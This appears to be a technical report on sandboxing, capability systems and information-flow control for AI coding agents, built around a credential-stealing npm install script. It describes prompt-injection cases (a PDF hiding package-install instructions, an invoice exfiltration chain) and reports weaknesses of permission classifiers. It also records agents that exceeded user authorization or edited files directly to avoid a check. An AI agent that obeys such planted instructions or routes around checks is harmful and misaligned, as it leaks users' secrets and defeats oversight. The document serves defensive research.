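*Capsicum* (Watson, Anderson and colleagues, 2010) added capabilities to FreeBSD, a free UNIX-family operating system. UNIX programs already use numbered handles, called file descriptors, for open files and network connections. Capsicum attaches a list of about 60 possible rights to a handle, such as reading or writing.

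A program can then switch itself into capability mode. From that point it can't open anything by its general name, such as a file path or a network address. If it has a handle to the folder `/lib`, it can open files inside that folder but can't use the handle to reach the rest of the disk. Programs it starts inherit the restriction, and none of them can lift it.

Some programs needed only small changes. The researchers added a basic sandbox to tcpdump, which displays network traffic, with two lines of code, and a stricter one with about ten. The Chromium web browser needed about 100 lines, compared with 22,350 for its Windows sandbox, but its developers had already divided it into separate processes. The compression program gzip needed 409 lines, about 16% of its code.

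Two surprises show how much existing programs rely on ambient authority. After tcpdump switched to restricted access, it could no longer look up server names, because a standard library tried to open a settings file after the switch. The new gzip at first ran faster than the old one because the chosen compression level never reached the restricted part. With that fixed, each run took 2.4 milliseconds longer than the old one, whatever the size of the file. Most ordinary operations on a handle slowed by about 0.06 microseconds.

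An install script that starts a compiler in the ordinary way would fail in capability mode. The usual UNIX calls for starting another program depend on global names, so Capsicum disables them and supplies replacements that use handles. Watson and colleagues call programmability the largest problem with Capsicum and similar approaches.

### SHILL

SHILL is a language for scripts that start other programs, and it avoids this difficulty. Moore, Dimoulas and colleagues (2014), in *SHILL*, wrote a prototype for FreeBSD in which each function has a contract listing the capabilities it needs and how it will use them. A contract for compiling the parser would look roughly like this:

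```
provide build_parser :
  {source   : is_dir && readonly,
   output   : dir(+create-file with full_priv),
   compiler : native_wallet} → void;
```

The function can read the source folder, create files in the output folder and do anything with the files it creates. The "wallet" is a bundle of handles to the compiler and the libraries it needs. The contract includes no handle for the network, so the function can't use the network.

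When a SHILL script starts an ordinary program, it puts the program in a sandbox with only the listed capabilities. Any programs started from inside the sandbox get the same limits or tighter ones. The programs don't need any changes.

One of the case studies is an installer for the text editor Emacs, with separate functions for downloading, compiling, installing and uninstalling. Only the download function can use the network, and only the install function can write to the destination folder, where it can't read, change or remove files that were already there. The uninstall function has a list of files it may delete. The capability-safe part of the installer is 91 lines, 45 of which are contracts. Another 114 lines collect the initial handles.

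This division would suit the parser well, because node-gyp could download the Node.js files in the download function, before any of the package's own code runs.

Another case study compiles and tests students' homework, so it runs code from students who might want to see each other's answers. In the stricter version, SHILL created 5,371 sandboxes and isolated each submission from the others. Grading took 1.13 times as long as without SHILL, and the complete Emacs installation was not measurably slower. The relative slowdown was greater for short tasks. Uninstalling Emacs took 6.6 times as long, though still under a second, most of it spent starting SHILL.

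The case studies show that people can write useful limits and that the limits are practical to use, but none involved a hostile package, so they don't show how well the limits withstand an attack. A sandboxed program also refers to files by name, so it can be tricked into misusing the access it has, a problem known as the confused deputy.

### Limits inside a running program

SHILL's limits would protect the credentials while the install script runs. But when the agent runs `npm test`, the parser runs as part of the web service, which needs its own access, perhaps to a database password. Restricting the parser separately then requires limits that work within a single program.

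LavaMoat runs each package of a Node.js program in its own compartment, where the package can use only what a policy file lists, such as Node.js's file functions or another package. It relies on Hardened JavaScript, a restricted form of the language. A function called `lockdown` first freezes the built-in objects that all packages share, so one package can't tamper with them to affect another. Most existing libraries run in Hardened JavaScript, according to the project description in Socket's *ses*.

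If the policy gives the parser no file or network access, any code in the library's main JavaScript file that tries to steal data would fail during `npm test`. But the compartment restricts only JavaScript, so if the policy lets the parser load the library's compiled C++ code, that code can do anything the whole service can.

LavaMoat's compartments don't apply to install scripts either. LavaMoat's *Protect dependency installation process with allow-scripts* describes a separate tool that runs only the scripts on an allowlist, much as npm 12 does. A script on the list gets the developer's full access.

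Deno, an alternative to Node.js, denies a program access to files, servers and environment variables unless the user allows it. The user can allow access to a single folder or server, and Deno can prompt the user when the program tries something new. The prompt describes a specific effect, such as reading a file, so it is easier to answer than a request to approve `npm install`. However, the permissions normally cover the whole process, so if a service may read its password file, a parser running in the same process may read it too. If the user lets a program start other programs, those run with the user's access, outside Deno's limits.

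WebAssembly is a format for compiled code that runs inside another program. A WebAssembly module has its own memory and can call only the functions that the surrounding program supplies. The WebAssembly System Interface, or WASI, is a standard set of such functions for files, clocks and similar resources. A module can open files only in folders it has been given, a design that comes from Capsicum. WASI has no standard function for starting another process.

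The parser's maintainers could compile their C++ code to WebAssembly and publish the result. The package would then need no install script, and the compiled part would need no access to files, because it takes text and returns data. The WebAssembly would probably run somewhat slower than ordinary compiled code, a drawback for a package the agent chose for its speed. The JavaScript around it would still need a compartment. With both measures, the parser couldn't steal the credentials during installation or tests, though it could still return wrong results.

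The systems differ most in how they handle an install script or build hook that starts other programs:

| System | What gets its own limits | Do existing programs work? | Can it hold a build hook that starts a compiler? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capsicum | A process and those it starts | After changes to their code | Only if somebody adapts the hook and the compiler |
| SHILL | Each program that a script starts, and whatever that program starts | Yes, once somebody supplies handles to all the files they need | Yes |
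| LavaMoat | Each JavaScript package in a program | Mostly, apart from control over compiled parts | No, install scripts run outside the compartments |
| Deno | Normally the whole process | Many do, with the right permissions | No, the compiler would run outside the limits |
| WASI | Each WebAssembly module | After recompiling, and sometimes rewriting | It holds the hook, but the hook can't start a compiler |

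SHILL is the only one that works with the parser's install script unchanged, and it is a research prototype for an operating system that few developers use. The sandboxes in Claude Code and Codex also restrict child processes, but they give every process in a command the same access.

### Objections

Existing packages are written to run with full access. They look for settings in the home folder, read environment variables and start programs by name. Hardy warned that some systems that added capabilities to older mechanisms ended up with the disadvantages of both, and concluded that capabilities have to be the foundation. Watson and colleagues took the opposite view and converted one program at a time.

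For package installation, the gradual route seems more realistic. Nobody will rewrite the whole npm registry, but only a small share of packages have install scripts, and SHILL shows that an operating system can limit unmodified programs. However, any unconverted program can still become a confused deputy. An install script could get around its own restrictions by sending requests to a program with full access.

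Packages in the same process also share memory. JavaScript compartments work because JavaScript code can't read arbitrary memory. C++ code can turn a number into a pointer and use it to reach data that nobody passed to it, which is why Miller and Shapiro exclude C++ from their model. Developers can contain such code by running it in a separate process or compiling it to WebAssembly. A separate process has to exchange messages with the main program, which takes time and makes the code harder to write and debug. For a parser that a service calls thousands of times a second, the messages could cancel out the speed gained by using C++.

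The hardest objection is that somebody has to decide what each package needs. Under SHILL, even `cat` needed eight handles to libraries and settings files, besides those for the program itself and its input and output. While writing the homework grader, the researchers found that the compiler also needed a library folder and a temporary folder they hadn't thought of. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that people make errors when they have to translate their own idea of protection into a very different language, and few developers think about their work in terms of file handles.

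Tools can help work out what access a program needs. SHILL has functions that collect the libraries a program needs, and a debugging mode that grants any missing access and records it. LavaMoat can generate a policy file, which the project's developers then edit. But a policy generated from the hostile parser would include the file and network access that the theft requires. It would be more useful to generate the policy from a release that others have examined, then check what access an update adds.

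Default limits could spare people many of these decisions. Install scripts that only compile code need roughly the same things: their own source, a compiler and somewhere to write the result. A package manager could give every script only this access and ask the user about exceptions, such as Cypress's download. If the default were too strict, the script would visibly fail, which is the kind of mistake Saltzer and Schroeder preferred.

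The code that enforces these limits can also be compromised. npm's page for the Hardened JavaScript package warns that an attacker who compromised the tool used to bundle it with a website could disable its protection, and recommends loading the package separately.

### AGENTCAP's tokens for tool calls

Recent security systems for AI agents use the word "capability" again, but with a different meaning. *AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a system that sits between an agent and its MCP tools. For each call, the agent states a purpose and a policy engine checks the request. If the request passes, the engine issues a signed token, which a gateway verifies before forwarding the call.

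In the banking example, a token for sending money is valid for 30 seconds and one payment, and the agent must first obtain a token for checking the balance. The recipient must also be supported by a trusted source, such as the user's request. A document the agent has read is not enough on its own.

An agent can pass a token on to a helper agent in the same session, but only in a weaker form:

`same action, same resource, budget′ ≤ budget, expiry′ ≤ expiry, depth′ < depth`

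The prime symbol (′) refers to the helper's token, and depth is the number of times agents may still pass the token on. Depth falls at each step, so the chain has to end.

Suresh and Gao tested the system on AgentDojo and on InjecAgent, another set of attacks that hide instructions in what an agent reads:

| Test and model | Attacks that succeeded without AGENTCAP | With AGENTCAP | Loss in tasks completed when there was no attack |
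|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 3.9 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 2.0 points |

Each figure comes from a single run, and no attacker adapted to the system. The checks themselves took less than a fifth of a millisecond. Some of the remaining attacks only made the agent write something, which a check on tool calls doesn't cover. Others used arguments or data fields that the policy didn't protect.

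These tokens limit the agent but not npm, the other deputy in the parser example. Suppose an installation tool receives a valid token for one install of @example/parser within 30 seconds. The gateway forwards the call, the tool starts npm, and the install script runs with whatever access the tool has. In Hardy's design, the compiler can't write to a file without a handle to it. With AGENTCAP, the gateway requires a token, but the tool behind it has standing access and can open the credential file without one. Suresh and Gao state that they aim to authorize the effects of tools, but AGENTCAP allows or refuses a call based on the call itself, its arguments and the session, so it is call-level authorization by this report's definition.

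The check on arguments could also block the installation of packages whose names come from untrusted sources. In the example, the user asked for a faster service and never mentioned @example/parser. If the policy protected the package name and treated search results as untrusted, AGENTCAP would refuse the install. The same rule would have stopped agents from installing the unregistered packages named in vendors' `llms.txt` files. It would also stop an agent from adding any library it had found by itself, unless the name appeared in a trusted source, such as a company's list of approved packages.

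## Tracking where data came from before letting it out

AGENTCAP's check on package names depends on where each name came from. Information-flow control extends that idea to all the data an agent handles. A program labels files, web pages and messages, and gives the same labels to anything the agent makes from them. It checks the labels before data leaves the machine or an important file changes. A script could still open the credential file, but afterwards it couldn't send anything to a stranger's server.

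### Labels for trust and secrecy

Each label has two parts. One records whether the data is trusted, meaning that no outsider could have influenced it. The other records who may read it, which in the simplest version is either everyone (public) or only some people (secret). The four possible labels form a lattice, here with the strictest label at the top:

```
            untrusted, secret
             /             \
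  untrusted, public     trusted, secret
             \             /
             trusted, public
```

When a program combines data, the result gets the lowest label that is at least as strict as each input's label. This is called the join, written ⊔. For example, a summary of a public web page and a confidential design document is both untrusted and secret:

`(untrusted, public) ⊔ (trusted, secret) = (untrusted, secret)`

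Many systems replace "secret" with a list of permitted readers, and the join keeps only the people who are on every list. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex's agent reads an email with sales figures, which only Alex and Priya may see, and another email that Alex and Marco may see. The permitted readers of a reply based on both are:

`{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}`

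The agent therefore can't send the reply to Marco without asking Alex, even if the reply leaves out the sales figures.

Two rules use these labels:

- Untrusted data may not influence a consequential action, such as changing a file that runs at startup.
- Data may go only to people and servers that have permission to read it.

*SPA* (2026) traces the secrecy rule to the Bell–LaPadula model and the trust rule to Biba's, both computer security models from the 1970s. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) applied these rules to an agent's tool calls and, with suitable policies, stopped every attack in AgentDojo. Their method works well for a tool that sends email, because the tool's inputs and recipients are known in advance, but a shell command can read and send almost anything.

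### How Flowsh follows a command

*Flowsh* presents a shell for agents that works out a command's label while the command runs:

1. Flowsh starts the command in a sandbox. The command's first label is the join of everything the agent has read so far.
2. When any process in the command opens a file, a monitor in the kernel reports it, and Flowsh adds the file's label.
3. When a process connects to a server, Flowsh adds the server's label before any reply arrives.
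4. A proxy checks each outgoing request against the label at that moment. It refuses a forbidden request, and the command carries on without it.
5. Flowsh stages all file changes. When the command ends, it compares the final label with the rule for each changed file, and either applies the changes or asks the user.
6. It stores the final label with the changed files and attaches it to the command's output, so later commands and the agent inherit it.

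At any moment, the command's label is:

`agent's context ⊔ files opened so far ⊔ servers contacted so far`

If a command opens a secret file and then contacts a server, Flowsh treats the request as if it might contain the secret, because Flowsh doesn't examine what the programs do with the data.

In the researchers' tests, commands with an untrusted label could change files only in the project and a temporary folder, except for Git hooks, editor tasks and similar files, which they couldn't change. A network request was allowed if either the server had permission to read the data or the label was trusted. The second condition lets a user ask the agent to send a private report to somebody new, since no outsider could have influenced that decision.

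### A package recommended by a PDF

In an example illustrating the system, a user asks an agent to find related work and compare it with a confidential project. One of the papers the agent downloads, `acme.pdf`, contains hidden instructions to install a package called `acme-compare` and run it on the project's design document. The package sends the document to the attacker.

A user who reviews each command sees an ordinary `pip install` followed by a plausible comparison, and approves both. A loose sandbox also allows both commands. A strict one stops the theft, but also stops the agent from downloading any papers.

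Flowsh lets the agent download and read the papers without asking. Reading the PDF makes the agent's context untrusted. pip then tries to write the package into a protected folder in the user's home, so Flowsh asks for approval. If the user allows the installation, the next command opens the design document and its label becomes untrusted and secret. The proxy then refuses the connection to the attacker.

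### The parser under Flowsh

In the parser example, suppose the project's files are trusted and only the developer's team may read them. The credential file has no label, so the default from the tests marks it as untrusted and readable only by the developer. The npm registry is untrusted and public. The policy lets the registry and nodejs.org receive data that the whole team may read. Suppose also that the labels on npm, the compiler and their settings don't affect the outcome.

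| Moment | Trusted? | Permitted readers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reads web pages about parsers | No | Everyone | Allowed |
| npm reads the project's `package.json` | No | The team | Allowed |
| npm downloads the package | No | The team | Allowed |
| The honest script downloads files from nodejs.org | No | The team | Allowed |
| The hostile script opens the credential file | No | The developer | Allowed |
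| It contacts the attacker's server | No | The developer | Blocked |
| It tries to upload the credentials to the npm registry | No | The developer | Blocked |

Unlike a fixed list of permitted servers, Flowsh can allow connections to the registry for the download and refuse them once the script has opened the credential file. The script could still upload the project's source code to the registry, which is allowed to receive team data.

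The protection continues after installation. The parser's files keep their untrusted label, so if the credential-stealing code is in the parser's main file, `npm test` gets the label when it loads the parser. Once the parser opens the credential file, the proxy blocks its outgoing request. If the parser copies the credentials into a folder of test data, the copy inherits the restriction, and a later command to publish the folder fails too.

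These checks apply only to commands that run through Flowsh. Git doesn't store the labels, so a colleague who downloads the project gets the files without them.

### Fewer requests, at a price

The researchers tested Flowsh with GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 knowledge-work tasks, such as planning a week or sorting software issues, and on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0. The agent tried each task three times. An ideal approver refused anything influenced by an attack and allowed everything else. The last column comes from separate runs of 19 attack cases, in which nobody could approve anything and the attacker fully controlled the model once it read the hidden instructions.

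| System | Knowledge tasks completed | Approvals per completed knowledge task | Terminal-Bench tasks completed | Approvals per completed Terminal-Bench task | Attacks that succeeded without approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose sandbox | 96.1% | 6.7 | 77.5% | 9.7 | 51 of 51 |
| Standard sandbox, based on Claude Code's | 76.5% | 5.7 | 64.4% | 10.0 | 3 of 39 |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 0 | 1.9% | 0 | 0 of 39 |
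| Labels on the agent's context only | 60.8% | 1.8 | 67.8% | 9.4 | 0 of 32 |
| Flowsh | 88.2% | 1.2 | 67.8% | 0.4 | 0 of 40 |

Compared with the loose sandbox, Flowsh reduced approvals per completed task by a factor of 5.8 on knowledge work and 22.5 on Terminal-Bench. The completion rate fell by 7.9 and 9.7 percentage points, respectively. The reductions in approvals are large partly because the loose sandbox requested approval before every shell command. A developer who already has standing permissions for common commands would avoid fewer prompts.

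In 39 of 45 attack runs with an approver, the first request Flowsh made was about the attack.

Without an approver, Flowsh completed 58.8% of the knowledge tasks, compared with 94.1% for the loose sandbox. It completed all 18 runs that used only trusted data, but 12 of the 33 that involved untrusted data. Most of the failures came from blocked network requests or tool calls that a person would have approved.

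With Flowsh, each shell call took 412 to 982 milliseconds, compared with 61 to 78 in the loose sandbox, and whole tasks took 17% to 34% longer. Flowsh also ends every process when its command finishes, so an agent can't start a web server with one command and test it with the next. This limit caused 21 of the 86 failures on Terminal-Bench with an approver.

### What an ordinary install would trigger

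Only 29 of the 181 completed Terminal-Bench runs with an approver included an approval request, but the researchers had labeled package registries trusted and the task files public. They didn't measure how often a package install would trigger a request if the registry were labeled untrusted.

Their rules suggest it would happen often. An untrusted command can't write to npm's download folder in the user's home without approval. With the default label, npm's settings file would also make the command's data private to the developer before npm sent its first request, and the proxy would block the request. Suitable rules for the download folder and the settings file could prevent both interruptions. But the settings file may contain a publishing key, so simply labeling it public would leave the key unprotected.

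*Tether*, which also tracks labels across commands, raised false alarms in 74 of 1,590 harmless runs, or 4.7%. Fifty came from changes to protected files, some of them during package installs. Another 17 came from commands such as a text search across the whole disk, which opens secret files even if the agent never uses their contents. The real rate could be higher, because the researchers had refined their policy on runs from the same benchmarks.

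Labeling the registry trusted avoids many requests, but it can let the theft through. Suppose the developer names the parser in the original request and the agent reads nothing untrusted before installing it. Flowsh's rules then give these results:

| Label of the npm registry | Label of the credential file | The script tries to send the credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted | Trusted or untrusted, developer only | Blocked |
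| Trusted | Untrusted, developer only | Blocked |
| Trusted | Trusted, developer only | Allowed |

The combination in the last row is easy to choose, because the developer created the credential file and has no reason to distrust it. But when all the inputs are trusted, Flowsh treats the transfer as the developer's own decision and doesn't ask for approval. Users can remove this exception so that secret data always needs approval before it goes to a server without permission to read it, but they would then see more requests. None of the 19 attack cases came through a package registry, so the perfect score in the tests doesn't cover this situation.

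*Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* points out that even an authentic registry can supply an unsafe or unintended package. Flowsh gives each server a single label, so it can't mark one reviewed release on npm as trusted and the rest as untrusted. A company could instead label only its own registry of reviewed packages as trusted.

### What an approval changes

When a developer approves a blocked request in Flowsh, the agent has to run the command again, and the approval covers only that run and the named destination. The data keeps its label. This approval is much narrower than a standing permission for `npm install`. If the hostile script had tried to contact the attacker, the developer would have seen the server's name before deciding whether to allow the connection.

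Approval is less selective for file changes. If npm's download folder triggers a request, approving it accepts all the command's file changes. Flowsh does this because a partial installation may be useless, but a developer who only wanted to allow the download folder also accepts any changes the script made to the project's source code, even if the request doesn't list them. The parser remains untrusted after the approval, so later commands that load it can trigger more requests.

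In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of approvals by letting the user endorse data, which changes its label to trusted. If an email contains ten harmless tasks, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. Endorsing the parser would also save approvals, but if it were the hostile release, its code could then send the credentials in the situation from the table's last row. A developer should therefore endorse a package only after somebody has examined that exact release.

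Label creep is the spread of strict labels to more and more data when a system has no way to relax them. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated it in groups of agents that carried out tasks of up to 20 tool calls. Dividing the work among more agents and keeping sensitive tools with a few of them slowed the spread, but no arrangement prevented it. They conclude that systems also need declassification, which means deliberately lowering a secrecy label. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which every piece of data carries every label, so the labels no longer distinguish anything.

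### Who assigns the first labels

Flowsh can combine labels automatically, but someone has to supply the first ones. For the knowledge tasks, the researchers chose labels to suit each task, such as one making a project readable by its engineering team. The low number of requests depends partly on this careful preparation, which a developer with a dozen projects might not do.

Services can supply some labels themselves. GitHub's MCP server can mark content from public repositories as untrusted and public, and content from private ones as trusted and private. These labels are a sensible starting point, but a private repository can contain a dependency that a stranger wrote. For other MCP servers, Microsoft has published a program that adds labels from outside the server. For each tool, someone must describe the structure of its results, write a function that passes labels on, and choose or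 write a policy.

General rules can't cover everything, because many of the rules a project needs are specific to it. In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the instruction files that 64 popular projects provide for coding agents. Of 1,127 rules that software could check, 73.6% needed information about the project or the current task, such as which files count as "upstream source". Their system lets the agent fill in these details and write its own rules. The agent's rules can add restrictions but can't loosen the user's.

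People will still miss some sources. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an experimental feature in its toolkit for building agents that treats data from an unlabeled tool as trusted and public. If a developer forgets a label, the checks stop protecting that data without warning. The Flowsh tests treated files as untrusted and private by default, so a forgotten label is more likely to cause an unnecessary request, which the developer will notice.

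## What people and models do with a list of effects

Flowsh sends a developer far fewer requests than an ordinary permission prompt would, but somebody still has to answer the ones that remain. Somebody also has to judge a predictor's list or a report from Caper. These can include the credential theft that the command text leaves out, but they help only if the approver reads them, understands them and knows what the user wanted.

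### How often people refuse

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. That August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%. Most prompts concern harmless commands, so even a careful reader would approve nearly all of them. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they read plans more closely. But people can reject a plan simply because they prefer a different design.

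In an experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they believed was an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, the classifier that can answer these prompts instead of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands.

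The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, so developers may be more careful on their own machines. But anyone who read the planted commands could have recognized the danger, which isn't true of `npm install @example/parser`.

The decline during a session is a reason to ask for approval less often, and it counts against a predictor that would have requested another approval in 17 of 18 workflows. But asking less often isn't enough, because about five out of six testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session.

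In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without an approval prompt. Many of these rules cover every command that begins with `python` or `node`, which Anthropic considers practically the same as allowing any command.

### How auto mode decides

Most of an agent's actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code automatically allows searches, file reads and edits to files inside the project. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the classifier, which works in two stages. A quick first check gives a yes or no and leans toward blocking. If it flags an action, the model reasons about the same information more carefully before deciding.

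Besides tool outputs, Anthropic withholds the agent's own explanations from the classifier, so that the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. The classifier can judge a script that the agent writes and then runs, because the script's text appears in an earlier tool call, but it can't judge the parser's install script, which is downloaded.

In Anthropic's first tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by employees. It missed 17% of 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorized. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorized, a mistake that a more complete list of effects wouldn't have corrected. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's history.

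*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 deliberately vague requests, which led to 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that exceeded the user's authorization. One reason is that the classifier never received edits to project files, which made up 36.8% of all the actions. Agents sometimes made these edits when their usual command was unavailable, achieving much the same effect without a check. Of the actions the classifier did receive, it missed 70.3% of those it should have blocked and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones.

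Ji and colleagues describe this as a stress test that doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%. Anthropic has since given the classifier more information about the project, after the AI safety company Apollo Research attacked it with invented cases. The classifier's miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

### What Android users did with permission lists

Android phones once displayed a list of permissions, such as "Read contact data" or "Full Internet access", before each app installation. The user could accept the whole list or cancel. This resembles approval by effects, because the list describes what the app will be able to do.

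For *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users and observed 25 others in person. About 17% of each group looked at the permissions during an installation. In the observed group, 42% didn't know the permissions list existed. Some of those who knew about it said they used to read it but had stopped.

People who read the list often misunderstood it. Only 3% of survey respondents answered all three comprehension questions correctly. The permission to place phone calls appeared under the large heading "Services that cost you money", and almost as many people thought it allowed credit card purchases as chose the correct answer. The researchers also asked each observed participant whether a particular app on their phone could send text messages. Only nine of 25 answered correctly, because people couldn't tell what a missing permission meant.

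Still, five of the 25 could describe a time they had canceled an installation because of its permissions. The researchers suggest that a few attentive users could protect the rest by writing reviews. This could also work for packages if a developer who discovered that a release stole credentials could warn everyone else about to install it.

In a later study, *Android Permissions Remystified*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015) examined which requests people would refuse if they knew what an app was doing. They gave 36 people modified phones for a week and recorded 27 million requests for protected resources. They then showed the participants screenshots taken when apps made certain sensitive requests. Thirty of the 36 would have blocked at least one, and together they would have blocked 35% of the 423 requests in the screenshots.

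The most common reason for not wanting a request, given for 53% of the unwanted requests, was that the app didn't seem to need the data. One participant couldn't see why an alarm clock needed their location. People also objected more often when the app was running but not visible. They gave these answers in a quiet interview, so the answers probably overstate how often people would refuse a request in the middle of a task.

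Apps made sensitive requests about 213 times an hour, far too often to prompt the user about each one. A follow-up, *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017), proposes that the phone approve requests that fit the situation, deny those that don't, and prompt the user only when the right choice is unclear.

### Three messages for the same install

Suppose npm has installed the hostile release of @example/parser in a copy of the project. The copy contains a fake credential file, and a monitor has recorded everything the installation did. The simplest message would list only the kinds of effect:

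```
npm install @example/parser
Effects: starts programs, writes files, uses the network
```

Like the predictor's six effect classes, this list fits both releases, and almost every other package with an install script. At the other extreme, the message could list everything:

```
npm install @example/parser
Effects: 4,118 entries

    1  write  node_modules/@example/parser/package.json
    2  write  node_modules/@example/parser/README.md
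  ...
2,317  read   ~/.aws/credentials
  ...
```

The theft is now on the list, and a program could search for it. A person would have to scroll past more than two thousand ordinary entries to find it. A third message could group the expected effects and describe the others individually:

```
Your request: make the web service faster
Proposed step: add @example/parser, version 3.1.0

Usual for this kind of install:
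  4,102 new files in the package folder, changes to
  package.json and the lockfile, a compiler run,
  downloads from npm's registry and nodejs.org

Unusual:
  The install script read your cloud credentials.
  It then tried to contact 203.0.113.40 (blocked).

Not tested: what the parser does when the service uses it
```

This message lets the approver notice the theft and compare it with the request. It also follows Felt and colleagues' advice to describe risks instead of technical resources and to leave out warnings about things that rarely cause harm. For the honest release, the "Unusual" part should say that the script read no credential files and contacted no other servers. Otherwise the approver has to guess what a missing line means, as the Android users did.

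It is hard to decide what counts as usual. Many install scripts read files that Wyss and colleagues counted as sensitive, often for harmless reasons. If the message listed all of these reads as unusual, developers would soon start ignoring that part. An attacker could also write an install script that has only the usual effects.

Grouping can also hide details. Wu and colleagues designed Caper to keep its reports under about 4 KB where possible. When a report gets too long, Caper first groups files by folder, then replaces them with counts. It always lists the number of events it left out, so the approver at least knows the report is incomplete. In the dependency check that read `.env`, Caper reduced 165 KB of recorded activity to 3.4 KB and kept both the read and the attempted connections.

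### Why the approver needs the task as well

An effect can be harmful in one task and what the user wants in another. Wu and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to remove old build files and compile a project again. The agent proposes `make clean && make`. In one project this deletes only the `build` folder, while in another it also deletes the source code and the project's history. A list of effects shows the difference, but the approver also needs the user's request to know that `build` was meant to be deleted. If the user had asked the agent to delete an abandoned project, removing the source code would be correct.

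Caper's model approver therefore receives the conversation along with the effects. A person who has just typed the request may not need a reminder of it, but someone who returns to an agent after an hour probably does.

Sometimes even the full request doesn't make clear what the user wants. In a case from Anthropic's records, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a project). The agent set out to delete branches from the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. An exact list of branches would help the user decide whether to approve the deletion, but another model reviewing the list would still have to guess what the user meant, so it should ask the user.

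### When a model writes the limits

A model could also read the task and write a policy before the agent starts. The operating system could then enforce the policy, and a person would only have to handle exceptions.

In *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?*, Yan, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested models on AuthBench, a set of 120 realistic terminal tasks. For each task, a model had to specify which files the agent could read, write or execute. The researchers then checked whether the agent could complete the task with those permissions and whether attacks still worked.

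The best models available often left out files that the task needed and, in the same policy, allowed access to sensitive files that it didn't need. For the parser, such a policy might omit the compiler's temporary folder but let the install script read the whole home folder. Giving the models more time to reason didn't solve the problem and only made each one more consistent in its own tendency to allow too much or too little.

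Dividing the work into two steps reduced successful attacks for every model tested. The model first worked through how it would carry out the task and listed everything it might need, then checked each entry and removed those it couldn't justify. For models that tended to allow too little, the two-step method also improved success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8%.

There may be no single correct policy. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish for their online services. On Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to email, files and other data, 29.8% to 33.3% of the tasks had several minimal sets of permissions, none of which contained another. The same was true of 3.2% of the Google tasks. Similarly, the parser's install script could download the Node.js files it needs from nodejs.org or read a copy in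 the developer's home folder, and somebody has to decide which kind of access matters less.

Training can also teach an agent to use less access. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, trained a small model on 1,500 tasks and penalized it for using more access than each task required. In the best of three training runs, the share of attempts with excess access fell from 4.56% to 0.79% on 500 new tasks that the researchers had also written. On an outside benchmark that offers a choice between tools with more and less access, the model unnecessarily chose the more powerful tool about as often as before (45.0% of the time, compared with 45.2%). Tu and Tu recommend such training in addition to permission checks and sandboxes. The training affects only the model, so it wouldn't restrain the parser's install script.

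### Acceptable steps that add up to harm

A user who reads a clear message about one command can still miss harm that builds up over several. In the main example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor only the total amounts. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note make the agent copy the individual invoice rows into `report.csv`. Later, the agent asks to send the file to the auditor. The user allowed that recipient, and nothing in the request looks wrong.

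The paper's Cumulative Consent Ledger, the system mentioned earlier that tracks where data came from, builds its approval message in four parts:

- It quotes the user's original restriction word for word.
- It names the exact action, file and recipient, taken from a trusted record instead of the agent's description.
- It explains the combined effect in one statement, here that the attachment contains raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor.
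- It links that statement to the recorded steps behind it, so the reviewer can check them.

The message doesn't say whether the action breaks the rule. The reviewer has to decide that.

The researchers tested the design with people. Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful requests, using one of four kinds of message:

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
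|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The action with its exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's restriction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organized by the ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Giving reviewers the facts accounted for most of the improvement in their decisions. The benefit of organizing those facts in a ledger is less certain. After statistical adjustment, the ledger reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the plausible range ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved seven of 30 harmful requests with either format.

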